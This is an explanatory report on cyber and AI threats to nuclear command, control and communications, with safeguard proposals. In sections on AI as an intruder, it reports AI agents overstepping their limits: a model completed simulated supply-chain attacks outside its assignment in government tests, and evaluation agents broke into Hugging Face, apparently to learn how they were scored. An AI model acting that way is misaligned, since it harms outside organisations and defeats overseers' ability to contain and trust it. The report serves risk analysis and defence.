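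Both positions can be true, because a system can work reliably every day, as the review implied, and still have hidden flaws that only a determined attacker would exploit. The public can't judge how serious those flaws are, because the government has good reason to keep the results of any tests of nuclear systems secret. These studies are also at least eight years old, and the Pentagon has had time to fix problems and to add new software.

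### Why a nuclear network is a difficult target

Lindsay, then a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that digital technology gives attackers more opportunities without making a successful attack easy. Every new sensor, program or connection enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder might get in. But digital systems allow stronger authentication, automatic error detection and detailed records of who did what. Better networks can connect more command centres, so losing one matters less.

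An intruder would first need detailed intelligence about the target's equipment and then specialists who understood it. A cyber operation usually needs custom engineering for a single target, and its planners can't freely experiment on that target the way bomb designers can test a standard weapon on a range. They would also have to predict how the staff would respond when something stopped working, because people can often switch to a backup or use a telephone. Once inside, the intruder would need a way to receive reports from the malicious software and update it unnoticed.

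American and Israeli agencies reportedly used malicious software called Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, an operation that Lindsay says took many years to prepare. He expects the command network of a working nuclear arsenal to be even harder to attack than equipment for making nuclear fuel.

Access is also easy to lose. The Defense Science Board calls offensive cyber power "a fragile capability" because a routine upgrade can close the way in, and defenders can usually remove malicious software once they find it. If an intruder had a 5 per cent chance of losing access each month, the chance of still having it after two years would be about 29 per cent. Those odds are more acceptable to a spy who needs access only once than to a government that wants to disable an enemy's missiles in a crisis, because the government doesn't know how long it will have to keep its access.

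For these reasons, Lindsay thinks that other nuclear powers are the most likely intruders and that non-state groups would have little ability to attack NC3. A government that interferes with a rival's nuclear forces would want its own nuclear weapons as insurance in case the operation failed or the rival discovered it. He thinks the most dangerous case is a country with a small, poorly defended arsenal facing a rival with strong cyber forces, as North Korea faces the United States. Unal and Lewis give one reason to think North Korea is vulnerable. Debris from a rocket it launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea, and someone could in principle have tampered with any of them.

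In the historical cases that Lindsay cites, the attacker wanted to stop the other side's systems from working. A Cold War programme called Canopy Wing aimed to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences before it bombed a nuclear facility in 2007, and the United States may have interfered with North Korean missile tests. These cases suggest that an attacker is much more likely to aim to block or alter messages than to issue a launch order.

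Lindsay's analysis rests on public information and general reasoning, so it can't rule out a simple mistake in a real system. The flaw Blair described shows that a well-funded organisation can overlook such a mistake for years. Lindsay's analysis also dates from 2019, when an operation of this kind needed many scarce human experts.

### What more automation would change

Automation adds code, which may contain flaws, and connections, because software that combines data from many sources needs a link to each. GAO considers automation and connectivity essential to modern American weapons but says both make them more vulnerable to cyberattack. Many officials told its auditors that putting weapons on the same networks as less protected systems puts the weapons at risk. If the Pentagon connects NC3 to its networks for conventional war, as it plans to, an intruder may be able to start from a part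 of the system that was not built to nuclear standards.

Automation would also give fewer people a chance to notice that something was wrong. A message that passes through four command posts has to make sense to the officers in each, but if software passes it on, it may need only the correct format. But people also cause many breaches, and GAO describes them as a significant source of vulnerability in any system. Automating routine maintenance could leave an adversary fewer insiders to recruit and fewer tired technicians to trick. The effect therefore depends on which people the machine replaces. Replacing someone who only copies data between systems may improve security, while replacing someone who compares that data with an independent source removes a check on the intruder.

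Automating the decision to launch would be the most dangerous change. Today, an intruder who alters warning data must still deceive a president, and one who forges an order needs valid codes. A machine with authority to launch would hold those codes or be able to generate them. An intruder could then change the machine's inputs, or the threshold at which it acts, and cause it to issue a properly authenticated launch order without having to forge one.

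The intruder might even do this by accident. Lindsay discusses the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which fires automatically and can't be switched off. A hacker who gained access might disable its sensors, trigger it on purpose or set it off by mistake during the intrusion. No known system works like that, and by most accounts Perimeter requires a person to act after its sensors detect an attack. But the example shows why a system that reacts automatically is dangerous even to an intruder who only wants to observe it.

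### AI as an intruder

AI has made some of the skills on Lindsay's list less scarce. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, one step above High in its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as High only seven months earlier. OpenAI assigned the Critical rating itself. It limits full use of the model's cyber abilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

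A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or equipment that the target trusts, which makes it one way to get into an isolated network. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

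Such a result doesn't show that Astra could break into NC3. Whoever builds a simulated network decides which flaws it contains, how much the intruder knows at the start and whether anyone is watching. An intruder in NC3 would face old, specialised and secret equipment, and might have to get a device through a guarded door. A simulation also lets a model fail and try again. If runs were independent, a model that succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time would have about an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in.

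AI agents have broken into real networks too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that was meant to be contained. The research group METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The attack is stronger evidence of skill than a simulation, and it shows that developers can fail to isolate their own systems. However, Hugging Face runs a public online service, so the agents did not have to reach a closed military network.

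AI could still change who is able to attempt a takeover. A model that finds previously unknown flaws could lift a group from the lowest tiers of the Defense Science Board's ranking of attackers to the middle ones. Reaching the top tiers is harder, because creating flaws in well-protected equipment may require agents, factories and years of access to suppliers. States that already have these resources could use AI to analyse stolen designs or write custom software faster. In 2013, the Board thought deterrence would continue to work only because the few states with top-tier abilities had so much to lose. That assumption would weaken if groups with less to lose gained the same abilities.

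The British test also points to a newer problem, because nobody had asked the model to attack those targets. A government might send an AI agent to spy on a rival's conventional military network, and the agent might follow a connection into NC3 without being told to. This is speculative, but it means that governments' motives no longer firmly limit what their tools might do.

### AI as a guard

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have some advantages. They have the software's source code and the plans of the network, which an intruder would have to steal or guess. They can have an AI search a new program for flaws before installing it, and repeat the search on a copy as often as they like. Fixing one flaw can stop an attack even if others remain, because an attack on a closed network usually needs several flaws in sequence. The Pentagon was already working on AI protection for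 NC3 in mid-2026.

AI could also look for intruders who had already got in. Computers log their activity, and an odd pattern, such as many failed logins from a distant location, may reveal a break-in, but people struggle to read so many records. The Defense Science Board found that successful intrusions often went unnoticed for a year or more, and recommended automating routine network maintenance partly to free staff to hunt for intruders. Software that checked all the logs every day could shorten the time an intruder had to learn the system. Lindsay's analysis suggests that this is the time an intruder needs most.

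AI would also make testing faster and more frequent. GAO found that the Pentagon had too few cybersecurity specialists and had left some programmes untested. AI could carry out some of that testing and help investigators tell a broken component from sabotage, as they had to do in Wyoming in 2010. For nuclear systems, testers would need to work on a separate copy of the system to avoid a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm.

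The defenders' monitoring software has the same problem with rare events as missile warning does. If a network records a million events a day and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff will have 100 false alerts to investigate every day and may start to ignore them. Repairs are also slow, because engineers must make sure that a change to nuclear equipment doesn't cause a new failure. Defenders may know about a flaw for months before they can safely remove it, while an attacker who finds it can use it immediately. AI that finds flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if engineers can repair those flaws quickly enough.

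A program that guards the network against intruders could itself become a target, because it needs access to much of the network. The risk is greater if it can act without approval. It might stop an intruder by cutting off a suspicious computer within a second, but a false alarm might lead it to cut a link that was about to carry a genuine order. An adversary who understood the program could trigger such a false alarm and block the order without breaking into the channel meant to carry it.

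## Why does the fear of being hacked raise the danger in a crisis?

A government that suspects a rival of hacking its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems can't be sure that its weapons would fire or that its warnings are true. It may respond dangerously, by firing early or letting junior officers launch, even if the intruder only wanted to read messages or there was no intrusion. A government that has hacked its rival may also take more risks than it should, because it thinks it has disarmed that rival. Researchers disagree about how likely these reactions are, and some expect the fear of hacking to make leaders more careful.

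### An advantage that works only in secret

A government can usually show off its nuclear missiles without making them much less effective, because an enemy who knows about them still can't do much to stop them. Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Red Square. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that hacking is different because a government that reveals how it got into a rival's network also tells the rival what to repair. For example, defenders patched their systems against Stuxnet within weeks of its discovery. A vague threat would reveal less, but it would sound like a bluff.

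This secrecy can cause a war that neither side would have chosen with full information. Suppose State A and State B both claim an island, and B threatens to use nuclear weapons if A lands troops there. The island is worth 10 points to A, and a nuclear attack would cost A 1,000. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. A thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that B would carry out its threat. Landing therefore has an expected cost of 20 points for a prize worth 10, so A stays away.
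2. A secretly breaks into B's NC3 and expects to be able to block nine launches in ten. The expected cost of landing falls to 2 points, and A now wants to land.
3. B knows nothing about the break-in. It still thinks A faces an expected cost of 20, so it expects A to back down and sees no reason to compromise.
4. A could prove that it has access, and B might then offer a deal. But B would also repair its network, which would raise A's expected cost to 20 again. A says nothing and lands its troops.

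If the hack works as well as A expects, the chance of a nuclear attack has risen from zero to 1 in 500. If the hack would block only four launches in ten, A has accepted an expected loss of 12 points for a prize worth 10. B may also escalate further than it would if it knew how weak its position was.

What happens next depends on what B discovers. The outcomes below follow Gartzke and Lindsay's analysis. In the middle column, any intrusion B "finds" is a false alarm, such as a fault mistaken for hacking.

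| What B finds | A has not broken in | A has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | War is most likely, because only A knows that B is weak |
| An intrusion it can't repair in time | B may give way to a bluff, or fire while it still can | B may make concessions, or fire while it still can |
| An intrusion it thinks it has repaired | B becomes more hostile | B becomes more hostile |

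Many writers worry most about the second row, where B fires because it fears losing the ability to fire. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the undetected break-in more dangerous, because a government that discovers its weakness may seek a compromise. They think the risk is highest when a skilled hacker faces a weaker nuclear power such as North Korea, which may take large risks because it believes its few weapons still work. But nuclear crises are rare, and the two writers describe hacking as adding slightly to a very small risk. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, begins to express the argument in formal mathematics, building on the game of chicken.

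The argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that nuclear powers know what their rivals have, but the long secrecy about Perimeter shows that they don't always. The second is that A would trust its access enough to risk a nuclear attack, although it can't test the hack without revealing it. Lindsay later wrote that the difficulties of gaining covert control over NC3 "cannot be overstated". A cautious government would therefore doubt that it could block nine launches in ten, so the danger is greatest if leaders are overconfident.

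### Spying on a network with two uses

A government that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a serious cyberattack usually takes months or years of preparation inside the target's network, which looks much like spying. The intruder's purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout first broke in to collect intelligence. Discovery is more likely in a crisis because staff search their networks harder, so leaders may learn of an old intrusion when they most expect an attack.

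The question is harder to answer when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls entanglement. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten shared command systems, including some in space or far from any likely battlefield. His *For Better or for Worse* (2019) reported that the United States increasingly relied on shared equipment, and that Russia and China probably did too. American cost-cutting since the Cold War had also reduced the number of backups.

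In a conventional war, each side would have good military reasons to attack this shared equipment. Early-warning satellites, for example, are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. If the United States deployed gliders with conventional warheads, it would have a reason to disable Russian or Chinese warning satellites, even if it did not intend to use nuclear weapons. Disabling them would also deprive the country that owned them of its earliest warning of a nuclear attack.

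Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, applies the same reasoning to hacking. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, American spies enter a Chinese military network to track conventional forces, but the network also carries nuclear messages. Chinese engineers find the malicious software, but working out what it does may take longer than leaders are willing to wait. Even if the engineers prove it can only copy data, someone could use the same opening to install something destructive. The copied data might also include the locations of mobile nuclear missiles, which the United States would need in order to destroy them in a first strike. Chinese leaders could therefore correctly identify the intrusion as spying and still see it as preparation for an attack.

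A country could wrongly conclude that an opponent is preparing a nuclear attack even if it doesn't fear losing all its weapons. If American officials mistakenly believed that Russia was hacking their early-warning system, they might think Moscow was trying to weaken US missile defences before a nuclear strike. In 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton describes two other ways a country could make the same error. Malware could spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or a government could blame its opponent for a third country's intrusion.

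Suspicion of a hack might make a crisis more dangerous even if no hack has occurred. A skilled intruder leaves few traces, so a government that thinks its rival's hackers are capable could believe it was under attack without finding any evidence. If an old component then failed, the government might see the failure as confirmation. The operators would also have a motive to blame hackers if they might otherwise have to admit a mistake. A false missile warning is easier to disprove than a suspected hack, because the missiles never arrive, whereas no similar event shows that there was never a hacker.

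Governments that worry about hacking may also take risks long before a crisis. They could remove the electronic locks from weapons for fear that a hacker would use the locks to block a valid launch. They could also give more officers authority to launch if communications fail, but an officer might then mistake a local breakdown for an attack. Such measures protect the "always" half of the always/never requirement but weaken the "never" half.

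Cimbala adds that hacking can damage the communication that leaders need to settle a crisis. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (2022), he gives the example of a computer virus that destroys or alters information in the other side's network, which might make an attack harder to organise but could also distort an offer to compromise. He also argues that smaller arsenals make hacking more alarming, since a country with fewer weapons and backups has less to spare.

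These dangers follow from how networks work, but they aren't enough to predict how leaders would respond. Leaders might decide that an intrusion posed no serious threat, or that it did but starting a war would be worse. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found that Chinese writers recognised how hard it was to distinguish preparation from attack, but didn't discuss how that might cause escalation. American policymakers did recognise that rivals could mistake spying for preparation. Russian experts disagree even about how serious the threat is. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, think isolated command systems are probably safe from hackers, while another says cyber weapons are probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

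### What players did when they could hack the other side

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used wargames to study how people would respond. They recruited 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

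The researchers randomly varied whether a team could hack its neighbour's NC3 and whether the neighbour could hack theirs. Either hack had a high chance of success and would stop nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. Teams wrote down their plans, and players then explained their reasons in surveys.

| Result | Only the team could hack | Both sides could hack | Only the neighbour could hack | Neither side could hack |
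|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the neighbour's NC3, first scenario | 45% | About half that rate | Not offered | Not offered |
| Attacked the neighbour's NC3, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, slightly over 30 per cent of the teams that had no way to hack the neighbour's NC3 still included such an attack in their plans and assumed it would work.

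Knowing that their own systems were vulnerable did not lead teams to strike first. No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as the reason for using nuclear weapons, and none of the teams that were only vulnerable used them. On those teams, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

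However, many vulnerable teams planned to delegate the decision to launch or to automate it. Schneider and colleagues give examples of these plans but don't report what percentage of teams made them. One team in the first scenario told its lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. A commander who mistook a broken link for hacking could have started a nuclear war. Another team wanted to put its command system on "an autonomous level". Automation would have protected that team's ability to retaliate, but it would also have removed the people who might notice a false alarm.

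Access to the neighbour's NC3 had the clearer effect on aggression. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included hacking NC3. Players often considered the hack low-risk because it was covert, and some wanted to follow it with air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. The researchers had described both hacks in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust their own and play down the neighbour's. State A makes the same mistake in the island example if it overestimates its hack.

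Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were of similar size, about six teams used them when only their own side could hack, and about three did when both sides could. The difference between six and three could easily be chance. But if the ability to hack had no effect, there would be less than a 1 in 500 chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would be ones that could hack.

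The games also made hacking more powerful than it probably is. The researchers acknowledge that a single hack could stop every launch only in a very centralised command system with few backups. They chose this worst case so that finding no effect would be meaningful. Players also faced no live opponent who could retaliate, and only about 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. The results are therefore better evidence of how a hacking advantage tempts people than of how often a real government would act on it.

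### Could the fear make leaders more careful?

Studies of real cyber operations, earlier wargames and surveys have found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews several explanations, including that hacking usually causes limited physical damage and arouses weaker emotions than open force. But the great powers had not faced each other in a serious military crisis since they acquired these capabilities, so the reassuring cases come mostly from milder disputes. Leaders' reactions to an intrusion that reads emails are poor evidence of how they would react to one in the network that carries launch orders.

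Fear of hacking could also prevent a mistaken launch by making leaders doubt an alarm. In the earlier crisis example, leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 per cent, and an alarm had about a 64 per cent chance of being real. If they also think there is a 5 per cent chance that a hacker will fake an alarm that day, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 15 per cent.

The same doubt makes a quiet screen less reassuring. If the leaders trust the sensors to detect 99 per cent of attacks, a quiet screen lowers the chance that an attack is under way from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If they think a real attacker would have an even chance of blinding the sensors first, it lowers the chance only to about 1 in 200. A government whose submarines could retaliate later can tolerate this uncertainty, but one that expects to lose its few weapons in the first strike may respond by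 delegating or automating the decision to launch, as some of the players did.

An attacker who doubts that a hack will work has a reason to hold back, but a defender who doubts the command system may loosen control over its weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* links the danger to the layout of the network. If most messages pass through a few large hubs, an attacker can be more confident of disabling the system and may be tempted to strike first. A network with many routes is harder to disable, but if conventional and nuclear forces share it, its complexity makes misunderstandings and accidents more likely. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses on a real nuclear network, but they help to explain why researchers predict such different effects from the same threat.

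### An intrusion that nobody ordered

All these arguments assume that a person decided to break in. An AI agent might break in without being ordered to, because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or had been hacked. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for dealing with such cases. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

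The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can break into an outside organisation without anyone ordering it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was not in a crisis, yet it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack only on 20 July, about a week after it ended.

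An investigator who traced the attack to OpenAI would still have had to work out its purpose. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored the agents. The victim could hardly have guessed this from the break-in. In a nuclear crisis, officials would be more likely to look for a military purpose, and the choice of targets might seem to confirm that there was one.

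Hugging Face was a far easier target than a closed nuclear network. Leaders who discovered an intrusion into their nuclear network on a quiet day could also spend hours or days investigating, because an intrusion by itself destroys no missiles. They would have only minutes if it coincided with a missile warning or seemed to be cutting the links they needed to order a launch. An accidental intrusion would then be as frightening as a deliberate one.

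Before AI agents could act by themselves, a government accused of hacking had officials who knew whether the accusation was true. Now the government might deny it in good faith and be wrong, or need days to find out. It might also be slow to respond. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that officials in Beijing won't talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. The hotline for AI incidents that Jiang proposes would have to overcome that delay.

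Machines could also escalate the exchange before anyone intervened. Jiang describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side interprets the response as an attack and answers with one of its own. Both governments might sincerely believe that the other had struck first, and it might take days to work out from the records what had happened.

The possibility of an accident could still help leaders who wanted to avoid a war. Cimbala considers a face-saving exit essential to managing a crisis, and recalls that President Kennedy gave the Soviet Union one in 1962 by promising not to attack Cuba. Blaming an AI agent could let both governments back down without admitting fault. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would have the same reason to blame an agent, so a rival might not believe the explanation even when it was true.

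## Which safeguards would help against which failure?

No single safeguard covers accidents, spoofing, takeover and the fear of hacking in a crisis. A promise that a human will decide doesn't correct false information on that person's screen, and a second radar doesn't stop a forged order. Of these safeguards, governments have been most willing to offer promises, which are easy to make and reveal no secrets.

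### Promises that a human will decide

The promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is the broadest American one because it covers both the actions that inform a president's decision and those that carry it out. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Britain and France adopted similar wording that year in a joint paper with the United States. The Trump administration repeated the promise in slightly different words in its report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise has therefore survived a change of president, but a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

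Congress put a narrower commitment into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to Kimball, it states that AI must not weaken the principle that people have to take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. That principle applies once the president has decided, for example when a crew turns its launch keys, and does not cover the briefing that led to the decision. The section states a policy and does not ban any particular system.

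The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 as a whole and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Unlike the Biden–Xi statement, the resolution mentions automation bias and the risk that AI will produce false or misleading outputs.

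| Text | Force | What humans keep | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Which actions are critical, and how much a person must check |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US law, as a statement of policy | Positive action in carrying out the president's decisions | The warning and advice that come before a decision |
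| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and execution |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Recommendation to states | Control and oversight of NC3 | What counts as control or oversight |

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, points out that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain and France had already made a similar promise, so a vote against the resolution is not evidence that a country wants machines to control its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider dislike of international controls on AI.

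The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether it has voted again. In October India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

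Russia came close to making a promise of its own in May 2026. In a report that Kimball quotes, it stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this approach "an immutable constant". The statement describes what Russia says it already does, and it would allow Perimeter if officers in the bunker make the final choice.

### What the promises allow

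Suppose software sorts the sensor readings, writes the threat assessment, ranks three possible strikes and recommends one, and the president reads the recommendation and approves it. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and with section 1638, because a person made the decision and other people carried it out. Whether it was consistent with the Nuclear Posture Review would depend on how much an officer had to do between the software and the president, though even an officer who only read the text aloud would technically be a human in the loop.

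American officials evidently don't think the promise excludes AI from their work. The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse large streams of data. Kimball, who quotes the statement, sees it as a sign of growing danger. The statement doesn't show that AI helps judge missile warnings, because STRATCOM has many other tasks.

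In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) returned in September to his earlier concern about AI's effect on what leaders believe. He added that AI could speed up their decisions and increasingly act on people's behalf. He distinguished nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. By that distinction, a president could keep all the authority while software changed most of what he or she knew. Shanahan called the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point and hoped the next meeting between the US and Chinese presidents would begin to turn it into concrete measures.

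The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use large language models for advice on how a conflict might escalate, because nuclear strategy depends on anticipating an adversary in unprecedented situations. This is reasonable in peacetime planning, when analysts have weeks to look for mistakes. It is much riskier during a missile warning, especially because language models in simulated crises have given different answers to the same question. None of the four texts distinguishes between the two.

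Kimball proposes more specific rules, which he calls firebreaks. Software that assists early warning or launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority. Militaries should also not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun. A physical gap is easier to define and inspect than "human control". It would stop an intruder who took over the warning software from using it to issue a launch order. But people would still relay the software's conclusions to those who can order a launch, so the gap offers little protection against a false warning they believe.

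### Evidence that the software has not processed

A person can overrule a machine much more easily with evidence that has not passed through the machine. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a fictional sergeant at an early-warning base in 2028. He used to judge each alarm by checking the sensor's settings and raw data. Under a new machine-learning system, he can no longer see the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to report whether a missile is coming. He suspects an error but has nothing to check the alarm against.

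One remedy is to keep the raw data available to crews and train them to read it. Officers with such data recognised the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 within minutes. But modern sensors produce far more data than one person can read, which is partly why software is used, and crews lose skills they seldom practise. It might be more realistic to give crews a small sample of unprocessed readings for each alarm, such as the original infrared image, and have them judge it before they see the software's result.

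Raw data also protects against some kinds of takeover, because an intruder who alters the merged picture would also have to alter the raw readings, which travel by a separate route, to avoid detection. It protects less against spoofing at the sensor, since the raw data would then contain the false signal. A second type of sensor is a better defence against spoofing, provided that its data also reaches people by its own route.

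Two programs that check for an attack are more likely to make unrelated errors if different teams build them with different methods and training data. The display should show officers both results rather than an average, because the results are most useful when they disagree. However, disagreement may delay a response to a real attack, so an adversary could try to cause it.

Falcone and colleagues also point out that a warning program will usually be right simply because attacks almost never happen. Operators come to trust it as they see it correctly report "no attack" every day, but a program that always reported "no attack" would have had a perfect record so far. Commanders therefore need separate figures for how the program performs on simulated attacks and on readings that resemble attacks, since they can learn almost nothing from its overall accuracy.

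Stating uncertainty helps if the number means the same thing in peacetime and in a crisis. A program could report how many times likelier a set of readings is in a real attack than in a false alarm, and leave people to judge how likely an attack was beforehand. The calculation uses odds:

odds of an attack after the readings = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the ratio is 99. In the earlier example, where only 1 alarm in 2,000 was real, the chance of an attack would still be only about 5 per cent. If leaders already had good reason to think that 1 such alarm in 10 was real, the same readings would change the odds from 9 to 1 against an attack to 11 to 1 in favour, a chance of about 92 per cent. Reporting the ratio separates the sensor evidence from political judgement and shows how much of the conclusion depends on that judgement. Officers would need training to use the ratio, and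 few people calculate odds well under pressure.

The program should also be able to report that a reading is unlike its training data. Falcone and colleagues give the example of software trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles that encounters a new North Korean one. If it had to choose between known categories, it could misidentify the missile with high confidence. Labeling the missile "unknown" would alert people to the problem. This safeguard does little against a skilled spoofer, however, who would try to produce readings that resemble the training data.

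### Tests and fail-safe reviews

In adversarial testing, skilled people or other AI systems try to fool or break into a system before an enemy does. It could fill the gap in end-to-end testing that the Defense Science Board found in 2013. Testers could feed false tracks into a copy of the warning software, corrupt part of its training data and try to reach a launch network from an office network. The tests should include the crews, because a false track that gets past the software may still look wrong to an officer.

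Testing that finds no failures offers limited reassurance. If 20 independent attempts to fool a system all failed, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 14 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Real attackers also choose their best method, which may be one that the testers never thought of. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no current simulation could capture all of NC3 during a real crisis, so exercises and wargames were crucial but insufficient. He saw this as a strong case for the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to introduce a risky technology to show that it is safe.

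Fail-safe reviews are broader than a test of one system. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Congress required a review with a similar purpose in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that take account of AI, including the intelligence, cyber and targeting tools around NC3.

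Her main argument is that AI undermines three assumptions that earlier reviews could rely on: that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that human judgement would remain central, and that engineers could test equipment adequately before using it. She adds that the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A good review team would therefore need both kinds of specialist, with enough security clearance to see how the parts fit together.

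Such a review could help against accidents, spoofing and takeover, because reviewers look for weaknesses without assuming what will exploit them. A government can also carry one out without a treaty, a rival's consent or a public admission of weakness. But the findings would be secret, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had acted on them. The review would also go out of date whenever the software changed. Reviews every few years made sense for equipment that stayed the same for decades, but a program updated every month needs a new check after each important change.

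A review should judge each use of AI separately, because a single rule for "AI in NC3" would treat different uses alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI might stabilise relations by processing warning data faster, but destabilise them by tracking other countries' nuclear forces. Predictive maintenance, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists among useful applications, could prevent accidents without influencing a president's judgement.

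### Removing the need to fire within minutes

Abandoning launch on warning would offer the same protection whether an alarm came from sunlight on clouds, a faulty chip or a faked attack, because nobody would have to work out the cause before the warheads were due to arrive. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Critics object first that the missiles in silos might not survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues trace the American policy to the 1970s, when officials feared that a surprise attack by thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force and its command posts. In reply, they cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis of a Russian attack that found the United States would have more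 warheads for each remaining target afterwards, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

These results weaken the objection, but they depend on assumptions about how many warheads Russia would use and how accurately they would land. China's expanding force could also change the results. The submarines at sea are a stronger answer to the objection because they could retaliate even if every silo were lost.

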